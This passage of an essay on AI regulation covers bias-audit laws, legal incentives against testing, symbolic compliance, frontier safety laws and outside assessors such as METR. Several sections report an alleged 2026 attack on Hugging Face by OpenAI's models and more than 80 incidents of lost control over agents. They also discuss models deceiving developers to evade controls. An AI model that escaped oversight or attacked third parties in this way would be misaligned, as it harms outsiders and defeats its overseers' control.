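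*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the findings and invited employers to correct them. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

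The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. Employers may also have emailed some notices to candidates after they applied, where the students could not see them. But even an audit that exists does little for an ordinary applicant if trained students cannot find it in half an hour.

### What an employer's silence means

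An employer has wide discretion over whether the law applies to it. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A bank that gives a software tool's score a weight of 40 per cent and the interview and CV 30 per cent each would need an audit, but a bank that uses the same software and gives the score 33 per cent and the interview 34 would not. Applicants cannot see these weights, and the law offers no formal way to challenge a bank's judgment about whether it is covered.

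Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether an employer that has published no audit is breaking the law or falls outside it. The students' findings are consistent with very different compliance rates. The 18 audits they found would mean that 90 per cent of covered employers had complied if 20 of the 391 used tools that the law covers, but 9 per cent if 200 did.

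The researchers list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have put the documents somewhere obscure, or may have notified candidates privately. It may also have completed an audit and decided that publishing it was too risky. A missing audit or notice therefore does not prove that an employer is avoiding the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and some or all of them may have been right.

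One employer replied that it used these tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Human recruiters judge those applicants instead, and nobody has to audit the recruiters' decisions.

### The price of publishing a bad audit

An employer that ignores the law faces a fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues say that discrimination cases can cost much more. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 might therefore prefer to risk a city fine than to publish a number that a rejected applicant could use in court. If publishing creates a 5 per cent chance of a $20 million claim, it costs $1 million on average. If the city has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a missing audit, not publishing costs about $55,000 on average.

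The comparison is sound in principle, but the figures are uncertain. The legal text does not specify whether the daily fine applies per tool, per applicant or per job advert, so an employer with ten adverts might owe ten times as much as an employer with one. The only settlement over algorithmic hiring that Wright and colleagues cite, with the tutoring company iTutorGroup, was for $365,000, less than the maximum city fine. That case concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants and did not involve an impact ratio.

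Larger claims are possible. In May 2025, a federal judge in California let older job applicants bring a nationwide collective action against Workday, a large supplier of hiring software. Workday denies that its products discriminate. The threat from the federal government has shrunk. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes, the kind that an impact ratio supports, but applicants can still sue on their own.

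Some employers appear to have hidden their audits. Wright and colleagues report that several auditing firms in a companion study said clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, but only nine of 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. One employer had removed an audit that showed low ratios in two areas and did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

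Employers publishing good audits and withholding bad ones would produce this pattern. It could also arise if employers with fair tools are more likely to comply, or if auditors remember their worst cases best. Wright and colleagues suggest that a client might pay for an audit and not post it because lawyers may advise that breaking the city's law is less risky than supplying evidence for a lawsuit. This explanation is the researchers' own, and they do not attribute it to the auditors.

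The clients who paid for audits found out how their tools performed and kept the results to themselves, so they were not deliberately ignorant. A deliberately ignorant employer would never order an audit, and no auditor would be able to describe the case. Wright and colleagues argue that employers have a strong incentive to remain ignorant, but their study could not count how many did.

### How the city enforced the law

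The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement for the period July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged the system ineffective. The responsible agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, relied mainly on complaints from the public and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's 311 helpline to make test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

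Even a working helpline would receive few complaints, because an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them has nothing to report. The department had not investigated why complaints were so rare. The Comptroller found that the law allowed the department to look for violations on its own initiative but that it seldom did, whereas Wright and colleagues had described it as lacking that power.

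The department reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which the department has not confirmed. They involved matters such as the auditor's independence, the data used in the audit and how the company had posted the audit. The department had not used its own formal procedure or asked the city's technology office for help.

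Timko and Schmidt mention that the 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the department did not check employers that had published none. An employer deciding whether to publish would have noticed that publishing a flawed audit could attract an inspector and that publishing nothing probably would not.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The first point is weak, since the department had hardly looked at the employers most likely to be breaking the law. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It refused to research why complaints were rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential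 violations the Comptroller had identified.

Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, warn employers that this quiet period does not make them safe, because the city could tighten enforcement quickly. As lawyers who advise employers, they have some interest in giving this warning, but a company that hid an audit in 2024 would have trouble explaining that to a more active inspector. The city has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

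### The allegations about Meta's research

New York's auditors described companies that hid finished tests. Current and former Meta employees have accused the company's lawyers of interfering earlier, while researchers were still deciding what to ask. On 8 September 2025, the Washington Post reported that two current and two former employees had given Congress documents about research on children who used Meta's virtual reality products. Two of the researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee the next day. The allegations concern virtual reality, not AI models, but a company could apply the same methods to AI research.

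According to the employees, Meta tightened its rules on sensitive research after Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal studies in 2021. Some of those studies suggested that Instagram made certain teenage girls feel worse about their bodies, and the leak led to hearings and lawsuits. The employees say that lawyers then screened, edited and sometimes blocked research on young people's safety. Meta allegedly advised researchers to involve lawyers to keep their communications confidential, and to describe findings more vaguely.

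Sattizahn also described an interview with a family in Germany, in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in Meta's virtual world. Sattizahn says his superiors ordered the recording and written records of the teenager's claim deleted.

Meta rejected the allegations, saying that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being, in its virtual reality division. It added that privacy rules require companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

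Meta's count of approved studies shows that it did not ban this kind of research. But the employees complained about studies the company refused and questions lawyers removed from approved ones, which the count does not cover. The privacy explanation is plausible for a recording of a child, but less so for a written note that a risk exists. The documents make the employees' case stronger than memory alone would, although the employees and their lawyers chose which ones to give Congress.

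American law also gave Meta a motive to avoid finding out whether young children were using its headsets. The main federal law on children's privacy online applies to a service for general audiences when the company actually knows that a user is under 13. A researcher who confirms that young children are using a headset can therefore create new legal duties for the company. Savage told the senators that Meta discouraged researchers from investigating this. If so, the law had made it valuable for Meta not to know, much as a duty to publish does for companies in the economic models.

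### Why ignorance may not protect a company

A lawyer could reasonably advise a company to test precisely because it might be sued. American courts have long expected manufacturers to know what an expert in their field would know. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeal court upheld a verdict for an insulation worker made fatally ill by asbestos. The court held that a manufacturer must test its products, and the case against the defendants included evidence that none of them had ever tested how their products affected insulation workers.

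Regulators have applied similar reasoning to AI. In December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission accused the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to spot suspected shoplifters without testing its accuracy, among other failures. Staff had followed or searched innocent customers after false matches. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance, when proper testing might have allowed it to fix the system and keep using it.

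Courts can also treat someone who avoids the truth as if they knew it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court said this requires a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate action to avoid learning it. A company could meet that standard if an employee wrote in an email, "don't run the bias test, we know what it will show", but not if it had never thought about bias, however careless that was.

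In some cases a company can be liable for a problem it did not know about. An employer can break American discrimination law by using a hiring method that disadvantages one group without good reason, even if it did not know the method had that effect. The EU's new product liability rules hold a software maker liable for a defect that injures someone, whether or not the maker was careless. If the maker defies a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker shows otherwise. The maker can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time was not enough to discover the defect, but not simply because it never looked for it.

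These rules make it riskier for a company not to test, but not testing can still cost it less. An injured person still has to discover the harm, connect it with the product and prove the case, often without the company's data. In the earlier example, the product had a 20 per cent chance of a fault that would cost $3 million to repair. Suppose that a jury's disapproval of an untested product raises the damages from $20 million to $24 million, while the lack of internal documents cuts the chance of paying them, if the product is faulty, from 25 to 15 per cent. Not testing then costs $0.72 million on average, compared with $0.8 million for testing.

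The argument for testing is therefore weakest where victims cannot see what happened to them, for example when software ranks their CV too low. No published study appears to have measured how often companies skip AI tests for legal reasons, and managers who do so have little reason to answer a survey about it.

### Privilege and safe harbours

A company can ask its lawyers to arrange a test, to try to learn from the results without creating evidence. Legal privilege keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court if their purpose is legal advice. American law also gives some protection to documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. DLA Piper, for example, suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their existing bias audits to fix any gaps before the city finds them.

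Privilege can encourage testing. In the earlier example, the company stopped testing because publishing a bad result would cost it $2 million. If privilege lets it keep the result confidential, the average cost of testing returns to $0.8 million, which is less than the cost of not testing. The company then finds and repairs the fault, and customers are safer even though nobody tells them why.

But privilege has limits. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that it protects what employees tell the company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. Even if a lawyer's memo about a biased chatbot is confidential, the other side's expert can still analyse the chatbot's logs. Copying a lawyer into an ordinary engineering email does not make it privileged. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach at the bank. The bank's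 lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. Safety tests are open to the same objection because they are a normal part of launching a product.

A client also loses privilege by using legal advice to further a crime or fraud. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, D.C., applied this exception to communications in which Meta's lawyers advised researchers about studies of teenagers' mental health. The ruling allowed the city's attorney general, who was suing Meta, to use the communications. Meta called the discussions routine and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings.

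Secrecy causes practical problems even where privilege holds. If lawyers limit who may read a test report, the engineers who could fix the fault may see only a summary, and a team working on the next product may repeat the mistake. An evaluator who wants to warn colleagues in writing has to ask a lawyer first. Outsiders learn nothing that would help them choose a safer product.

A safe harbour gives an organisation some legal protection in return for behaviour that the law wants to encourage. If it cut the cost of publishing a bad result from $2 million to $0.5 million for the company in the example, testing and publishing would cost $0.9 million on average, and the company would do both. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body had offered such protection to employers that publish audits under Local Law 144, so an employer that published a ratio of 0.7 had to accept the full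 legal risk. Connecticut's new law is a small step towards a safe harbour, because from October 2027 courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

Legal protection for testing has to depend on the quality of the test and on what the company does next. Otherwise a company could gain protection by running an easy test and avoiding a harder one. American lending law has dealt with part of this problem since the 1990s. A lender can test itself for discrimination, for instance by sending in people who pose as borrowers of different races, and keep the results out of court, but only if the test was voluntary and the lender takes appropriate steps to correct any likely violation. Analysing existing loan files does not count, because those records were already available as evidence.

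A retailer with a similar protection could send its chatbot the same complaint under 500 different names and fix any problems it found, without worrying that the results would appear in a lawsuit. The lending rule encourages testing, but it also discourages transparency, because a lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily shows the results to the public or even to a government agency.

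## How organisations respond to regulatory scrutiny

If a regulator orders the retailer to check every three months whether its chatbot offers vouchers fairly, the retailer could run the checks and fix any problems it finds, which would be real change. It could instead write a fairness policy, have someone sign a form each quarter and leave the chatbot unchanged, which would be symbolic compliance. It could redefine the chatbot so that the rule no longer applies, for instance by having an employee click "approve" on every voucher and calling the software an assistant. It could also switch off the vouchers or postpone the launch in that country. An outsider may need months to tell real change from symbolic compliance, because both usually begin with a new policy.

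### How AI companies have reacted

Meta had to change its advertising software after settling a case in June 2022 in which the US Department of Justice accused it of distributing housing adverts in a discriminatory way. The two sides then agreed on numerical targets. By the end of 2023, for about 92 per cent of housing adverts, the proportions of men and women among the people who saw the advert had to be within 10 per cent of their proportions in the eligible audience. The same limit applied to estimated race and ethnicity for 81 per cent of housing adverts. An outside reviewer checked the results, so Meta could not meet the agreement with a policy document alone.

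*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the new system by buying adverts. The system reduced the gaps, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people. The settlement allowed this because compliance depended on the balance of the audience, not on how many people saw the advert.

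In December 2016, Uber offered rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit California required. It argued that the cars were not legally "autonomous" because an employee sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The state revoked the registrations of 16 cars within a week, and Uber moved its cars to Arizona, where the rules were looser. The move shifted the risk to other people without reducing it, and in March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

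A delay can also lead to improvements. Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. A month later, Google launched Bard with clearer privacy information and more controls for users. Meta, by contrast, said in July 2024 that it would withhold its next multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) from the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. That kept the models' benefits, as well as any faults, from Europeans and put pressure on lawmakers.

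Some companies challenge the rules in court. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The case had reached a federal appeal court by July 2026, when a free-speech organisation argued in the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that such laws help people make informed decisions about AI. The dispute does not concern safety tests, but a victory for xAI could encourage developers to challenge requirements to disclose them too.

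### Why policy and daily work drift apart

Organisations can comply symbolically even when their managers are honest. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, funders and the public expect them. An organisation without a safety committee looks irresponsible, whether or not the committee would make anything safer. But the expected structure may not suit the work, so staff keep their daily work separate from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then avoid inspecting the work too closely and assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

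A retailer's quarterly form for the regulator might ask for one overall fairness score for its chatbot. The engineers know that this score misses most of what can go wrong, so they fill in the form for the regulator and test the chatbot separately, when they have time. The form is accurate and the retailer's policy is in force, but neither affects how the chatbot behaves.

In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, Lauren Edelman (1992) used a survey of 346 American organisations to examine how employers respond to an ambiguous law. Civil rights law banned discrimination at work but left employers wide latitude to decide what compliance meant. They responded by creating equal opportunity offices and written rules as visible signs that they took the law seriously. According to Deng and colleagues, legal scholars later found that courts came to treat such procedures as evidence of diligence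 even where practices had not changed, so employers had in effect helped to set the standard that judges applied to them.

Formal structures can still do some good. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management. Making a committee or a full-time member of staff responsible for progress did much more. An AI company might likewise gain more from making an executive responsible for test results than from sending all its engineers on a training course.

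Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect in May 2018. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (Degeling, Utz and colleagues, 2019) tracked the most popular websites in each EU country and found that the share with a notice about cookies, which are files that can track visitors, rose from 46 to 62 per cent between January and May that year. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 British websites and found that only 11.8 per cent of their consent notices met minimal legal requirements, so counting notices alone would have overstated compliance.

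There appears to be no comparable study yet of AI developers' documents before and after the new safety laws. Such a study would be hard to do well because models have changed so quickly that a system card in 2026 may be longer because the model is more dangerous, rather than because of the laws.

### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 places its strictest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish and follow a frontier safety policy, which the law calls a framework, and review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. When they release a model, they must summarise their risk assessments, the results and any involvement of outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models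 they use internally.

SB 53 does not specify which tests developers must run or what result should stop a release. Developers may also weaken their frameworks as long as they explain why, so the law could not have forced Anthropic to keep its promise to pause. They may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

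Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. They cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a separate analysis from the California Legislature.

The narrower definition may have excluded the best-known safety incident of 2026. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, but nobody reported a death or injury, and there is no sign that the damage approached $1 billion. Without such harm, the attack would count as a "critical safety incident" only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and lawyers could dispute whether they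 did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to both and takes effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

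Developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had duties under EU law since 2 August 2025. The strictest duties cover models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to do this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers send most of the resulting documents to the European Commission's AI Office, so Europe's regulators may learn much more than its public.

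| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting an incident | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

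For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine is about $1 million in California, or 26 minutes of revenue, and $600 million in Europe. A Californian fine would matter mainly because it would bring bad publicity and could be used in other lawsuits.

### Published frameworks and alleged breaches

Large developers have published what California requires, at least in outline. Anthropic released a compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Each company also keeps a separate safety policy that it wrote voluntarily. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and says that the newer document explains how its practices fit the legal requirements. Keeping two documents may be a sensible way to serve several regulators, but it also makes decoupling possible, since staff can work from one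 document while the regulator reads the other.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. It said OpenAI had rated its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a high cybersecurity risk but released it without the safeguards against misbehaviour that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading but accepted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods, and that it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

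OpenAI may always have intended its wording to mean this. But it was judging its own product by its own wording, as it did when it decided that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Unlike Uber, it did not have to persuade anyone that a public statute meant something unusual.

In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the system cards for the company's next three major releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no such tiers. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not cover loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it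 had complied with the California law.

Anyone can confirm that the tiers are missing, but that does not show why. OpenAI may have assigned them internally and failed to publish them, in which case the dispute is only about disclosure. If it never assigned them, the framework was a promise to the regulator that did not reach the people who test models. That would be symbolic compliance almost as Meyer and Rowan described it.

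Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of developers under SB 53, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that promises three tiers in each of four categories can break that promise in twelve ways, but a promise to "consider relevant risks" is almost impossible to break. SB 53 therefore gives lawyers a reason to make the next framework vaguer. Public criticism discourages vagueness, but it can only embarrass a company, whereas violating SB 53 can cost it $1 million.

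California does not appear to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, after opening an investigation and serving a subpoena in September. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and continued risky tests despite evidence that it could not contain its models.

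OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The subpoena and investigation brought out a figure that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. The undisclosed incidents may have been minor, and companies can count such events in several ways. California Attorney General Rob Bonta says OpenAI refused to give details that would settle these questions and sent mostly public material and redacted messages.

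OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI. He pointed to technical and independent reports that the company had published since the attack, and said that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. No court has ruled on the allegations. The lawsuit gives OpenAI a reason to have its lawyers approve every new statement about an incident, so the public may learn less about incidents even if Bonta learns more.

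The older laws could lead to larger penalties than SB 53. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If 80 incidents were counted once against each of the two OpenAI entities in the case, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count each misleading statement as a separate violation. On that basis, a California appeal court in 2022 upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of surgical mesh.

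### When companies report their own violations

Environmental regulators have relied on companies to report their own violations for much longer than AI regulators have. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of a fine.

In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel assembled a national dataset of facilities that had used this policy and compared them with others. Facilities were more likely to report a violation if regulators had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if state law gave them immunity for violations they disclosed.

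Recent inspections and immunity would both give a factory a financial reason to report its own violations. Suppose a violation costs the factory $200,000 if an inspector finds it and $20,000 if the factory reports it. Reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 10 per cent, and a recent inspection can raise a manager's estimate above that. Full immunity removes the $20,000, so reporting is cheaper however small the chance of discovery. But regulators do not choose facilities at random, so those they inspect may have more violations to report. Short and Toffel adjusted for differences between facilities, but an adjustment can miss whatever made an inspector suspicious.

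Their second study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined whether American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to police themselves from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to follow through if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

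Close surveillance was associated with more follow-through on promised reforms, while explicit threats were associated with less. Short and Toffel suggest that threats can weaken a company's own motivation to behave well. A manager who promises reform to end an investigation also has less reason to follow through once it ends. In a later study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that voluntarily reported violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, so self-reporting was not generally a trick to keep inspectors away.

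The comparison with AI is weakest where it depends on inspectors. An official can visit a factory and compare its emissions with a legal limit, but SB 53 creates no inspectorate, and only the attorney general can sue for its penalties. The law also sets no equivalent of an emissions limit, so honest experts may disagree about whether a developer has broken it. Edelman connected this kind of ambiguity with symbolic structures.

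A factory also usually knows what it is emitting, whereas an AI developer may not know what its models have done. OpenAI says it learned of its models' attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report. A regulator could therefore learn little from an absence of reports, just as New Yorkers can learn little from a missing bias audit.

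AI regulators have one advantage, because they need to watch perhaps a dozen frontier developers, while the EPA must watch many thousands of factories. Even a small office could examine every major release, and each developer would know that its rivals faced the same attention. If the findings on environmental regulation also apply to AI, these examinations would do more to make companies keep their promises than a larger fine that they seldom expect to pay. The findings also suggest that regulators should check promises OpenAI made after the subpoena more carefully than promises it made before anyone was investigating it.

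### Budgets and form-filling

Responsible AI staff welcome regulation because it helps them argue for bigger budgets. According to Deng and colleagues, they argue that the product can't be sold without their work, which is most effective in companies whose legal departments already have influence. A law with large fines can also lead practitioners to give an issue higher priority, as happened with privacy. Practitioners ranked privacy as the most important concern in all four surveys that compared it with others such as fairness and transparency, and many Europeans said they had first learned about such issues through the GDPR.

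A rule can also lead to work that is useful beyond the rule's immediate purpose. Delaney and colleagues give the example of rules that require companies to explain an AI system's decisions. A developer might improve its explanation methods to satisfy a bank's regulator, then use them to find out why a model behaves dangerously.

Practitioners complain that regulation turns their work into form-filling and adds to their workload without reducing harm. The reviewed studies found that organisations in finance, recruitment and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied, often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people with the expertise to do it.

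Both accounts come mostly from interviews with people who would like bigger budgets, so their praise for regulation deserves some caution. Their complaints about it are more persuasive because regulation brings them money. The accounts are also compatible. A company will pay for a report if the law requires one, but whether it runs better tests depends on what the report has to contain. A company can answer "Did you test for bias?" in one word. Reporting the largest gap it found, what it did about the gap and who approved the release would take longer, but the company couldn't do so honestly without some testing.

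Deng and colleagues favour requiring companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found. This recommendation is sensible but largely untested, and it would also strengthen companies' legal reasons not to test their systems.

### Whether rules take staff away from safety

Developers argue that overlapping rules waste the time of scarce specialists. In a letter to California's governor, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 grants a small part of this request. The state may accept an equivalent federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules, but developers must still publish a framework and test results.

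Suppose a developer releases six models a year under four sets of rules, and a separate report on each model for each regulator takes 60 working days. The reports would take 1,440 days a year, or about six and a half people working full-time. If one report per model could satisfy all four regulators with five days of changes for each, the total would be 480 days, or just over two people. In a team of 30 evaluators, the difference would free about one person in seven for testing.

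The case for common rules is most convincing in an emergency. A developer whose model has escaped its test environment may soon have to notify New York, California and the EU, each by a different deadline. The engineers who understand the incident are also trying to stop it, and each regulator may ask them slightly different questions.

Supporters of the rules can answer that the calculation assumes evaluators write the reports. A large developer can hire compliance staff to do most of the writing, and engineers would have to establish what happened even if no report were required. SB 53 also lets a developer put its risk summaries in the system card it would publish anyway. The argument that detailed rules displace safety work applies poorly to SB 53, which leaves the choice of tests to the developer. It would be stronger against a law that prescribed particular tests, because evaluators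 could be kept busy running outdated tests while new dangers went unexamined.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it called for the law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. Six and a half full-time staff are a trivial expense for OpenAI but a serious one for a developer with 40 employees. The $500 million threshold protects such a company from SB 53's heaviest duties, so how far regulation favours the largest developers will depend partly on whether lawmakers keep that threshold when they extend the law.

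## Outside assessors and protected reporting

A law can make a developer publish its test results, but some of the evidence behind them would help attackers or competitors if published. The developer can instead show that evidence to a few outsiders and let them publish their conclusions. A government or an employer can also make candour less risky by promising not to punish people who report their own mistakes. Frontier developers gave several outside groups this kind of access during 2026, while most experience with protected reporting comes from aviation and medicine.

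### METR's pilot with four companies

METR, the nonprofit that tested OpenAI's o3 in 2025, ran the broadest of these assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examines the risks from AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked at what the companies were using internally, whether or not they planned to release it.

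Each company first gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning text. It also supplied private information about what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft for information, not approval, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

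The companies could not block the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements in which METR had needed a company's approval to publish. But each company could redact or anonymise its own information, and METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information, so it could have read METR's private report about itself first.

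METR wrote that it accepted these terms because its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this reliance affected both the design of the pilot and smaller judgments. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capability or safety. METR says it still stands by its conclusions.

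Dropping a claim you cannot defend is ordinary good practice. The public lost more from the decision to avoid comparisons. Anthropic looked worse than its competitors in May 2025 because only Anthropic had published a blackmail test. An assessor with access to four companies is well placed to correct that kind of distortion. METR's admission is good evidence, since METR gained nothing by making it.

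Money does not seem to be the main reason for this caution. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to pay for risk assessments and incident investigations. METR says companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. Its donors can't give it access to unreleased models, and a company that disliked one report could decline to take part in the next.

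### What a silent exit gains and loses

Suppose three of ten developers have a serious weakness in how they control their models. If an assessor announces every withdrawal, perhaps only five developers agree to take part, one of them weak, and all five stay to the end. The public reads five assessments, one of which is bad. If developers can withdraw silently, perhaps all ten take part, and the three weak ones read their private reports and leave. The public then reads seven good assessments, although 30 per cent of the industry has a serious weakness.

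The silent exit still does some good in this example. Three weak developers, rather than one, have heard about their problem from an outsider and may now fix it, though nobody outside can check whether they do.

Readers cannot tell why a company is missing, a difficulty that Ronald Dye described in the theory of disclosure. The company may not have been invited, may have declined, or may have left after a bad private report. METR has not said that any company left its pilot, but under these terms it would have had to keep a departure confidential.

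An assessor could publish the number of companies that started an assessment without naming them. That would work with 200 companies but hardly with five, because a journalist who saw only four in the report would have few companies to check to find the one that withdrew. A better rule would let companies leave silently only until they receive the private report. They could still withdraw if the process became too intrusive or expensive, but they could not wait to see the results before deciding.

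### Six days at OpenAI

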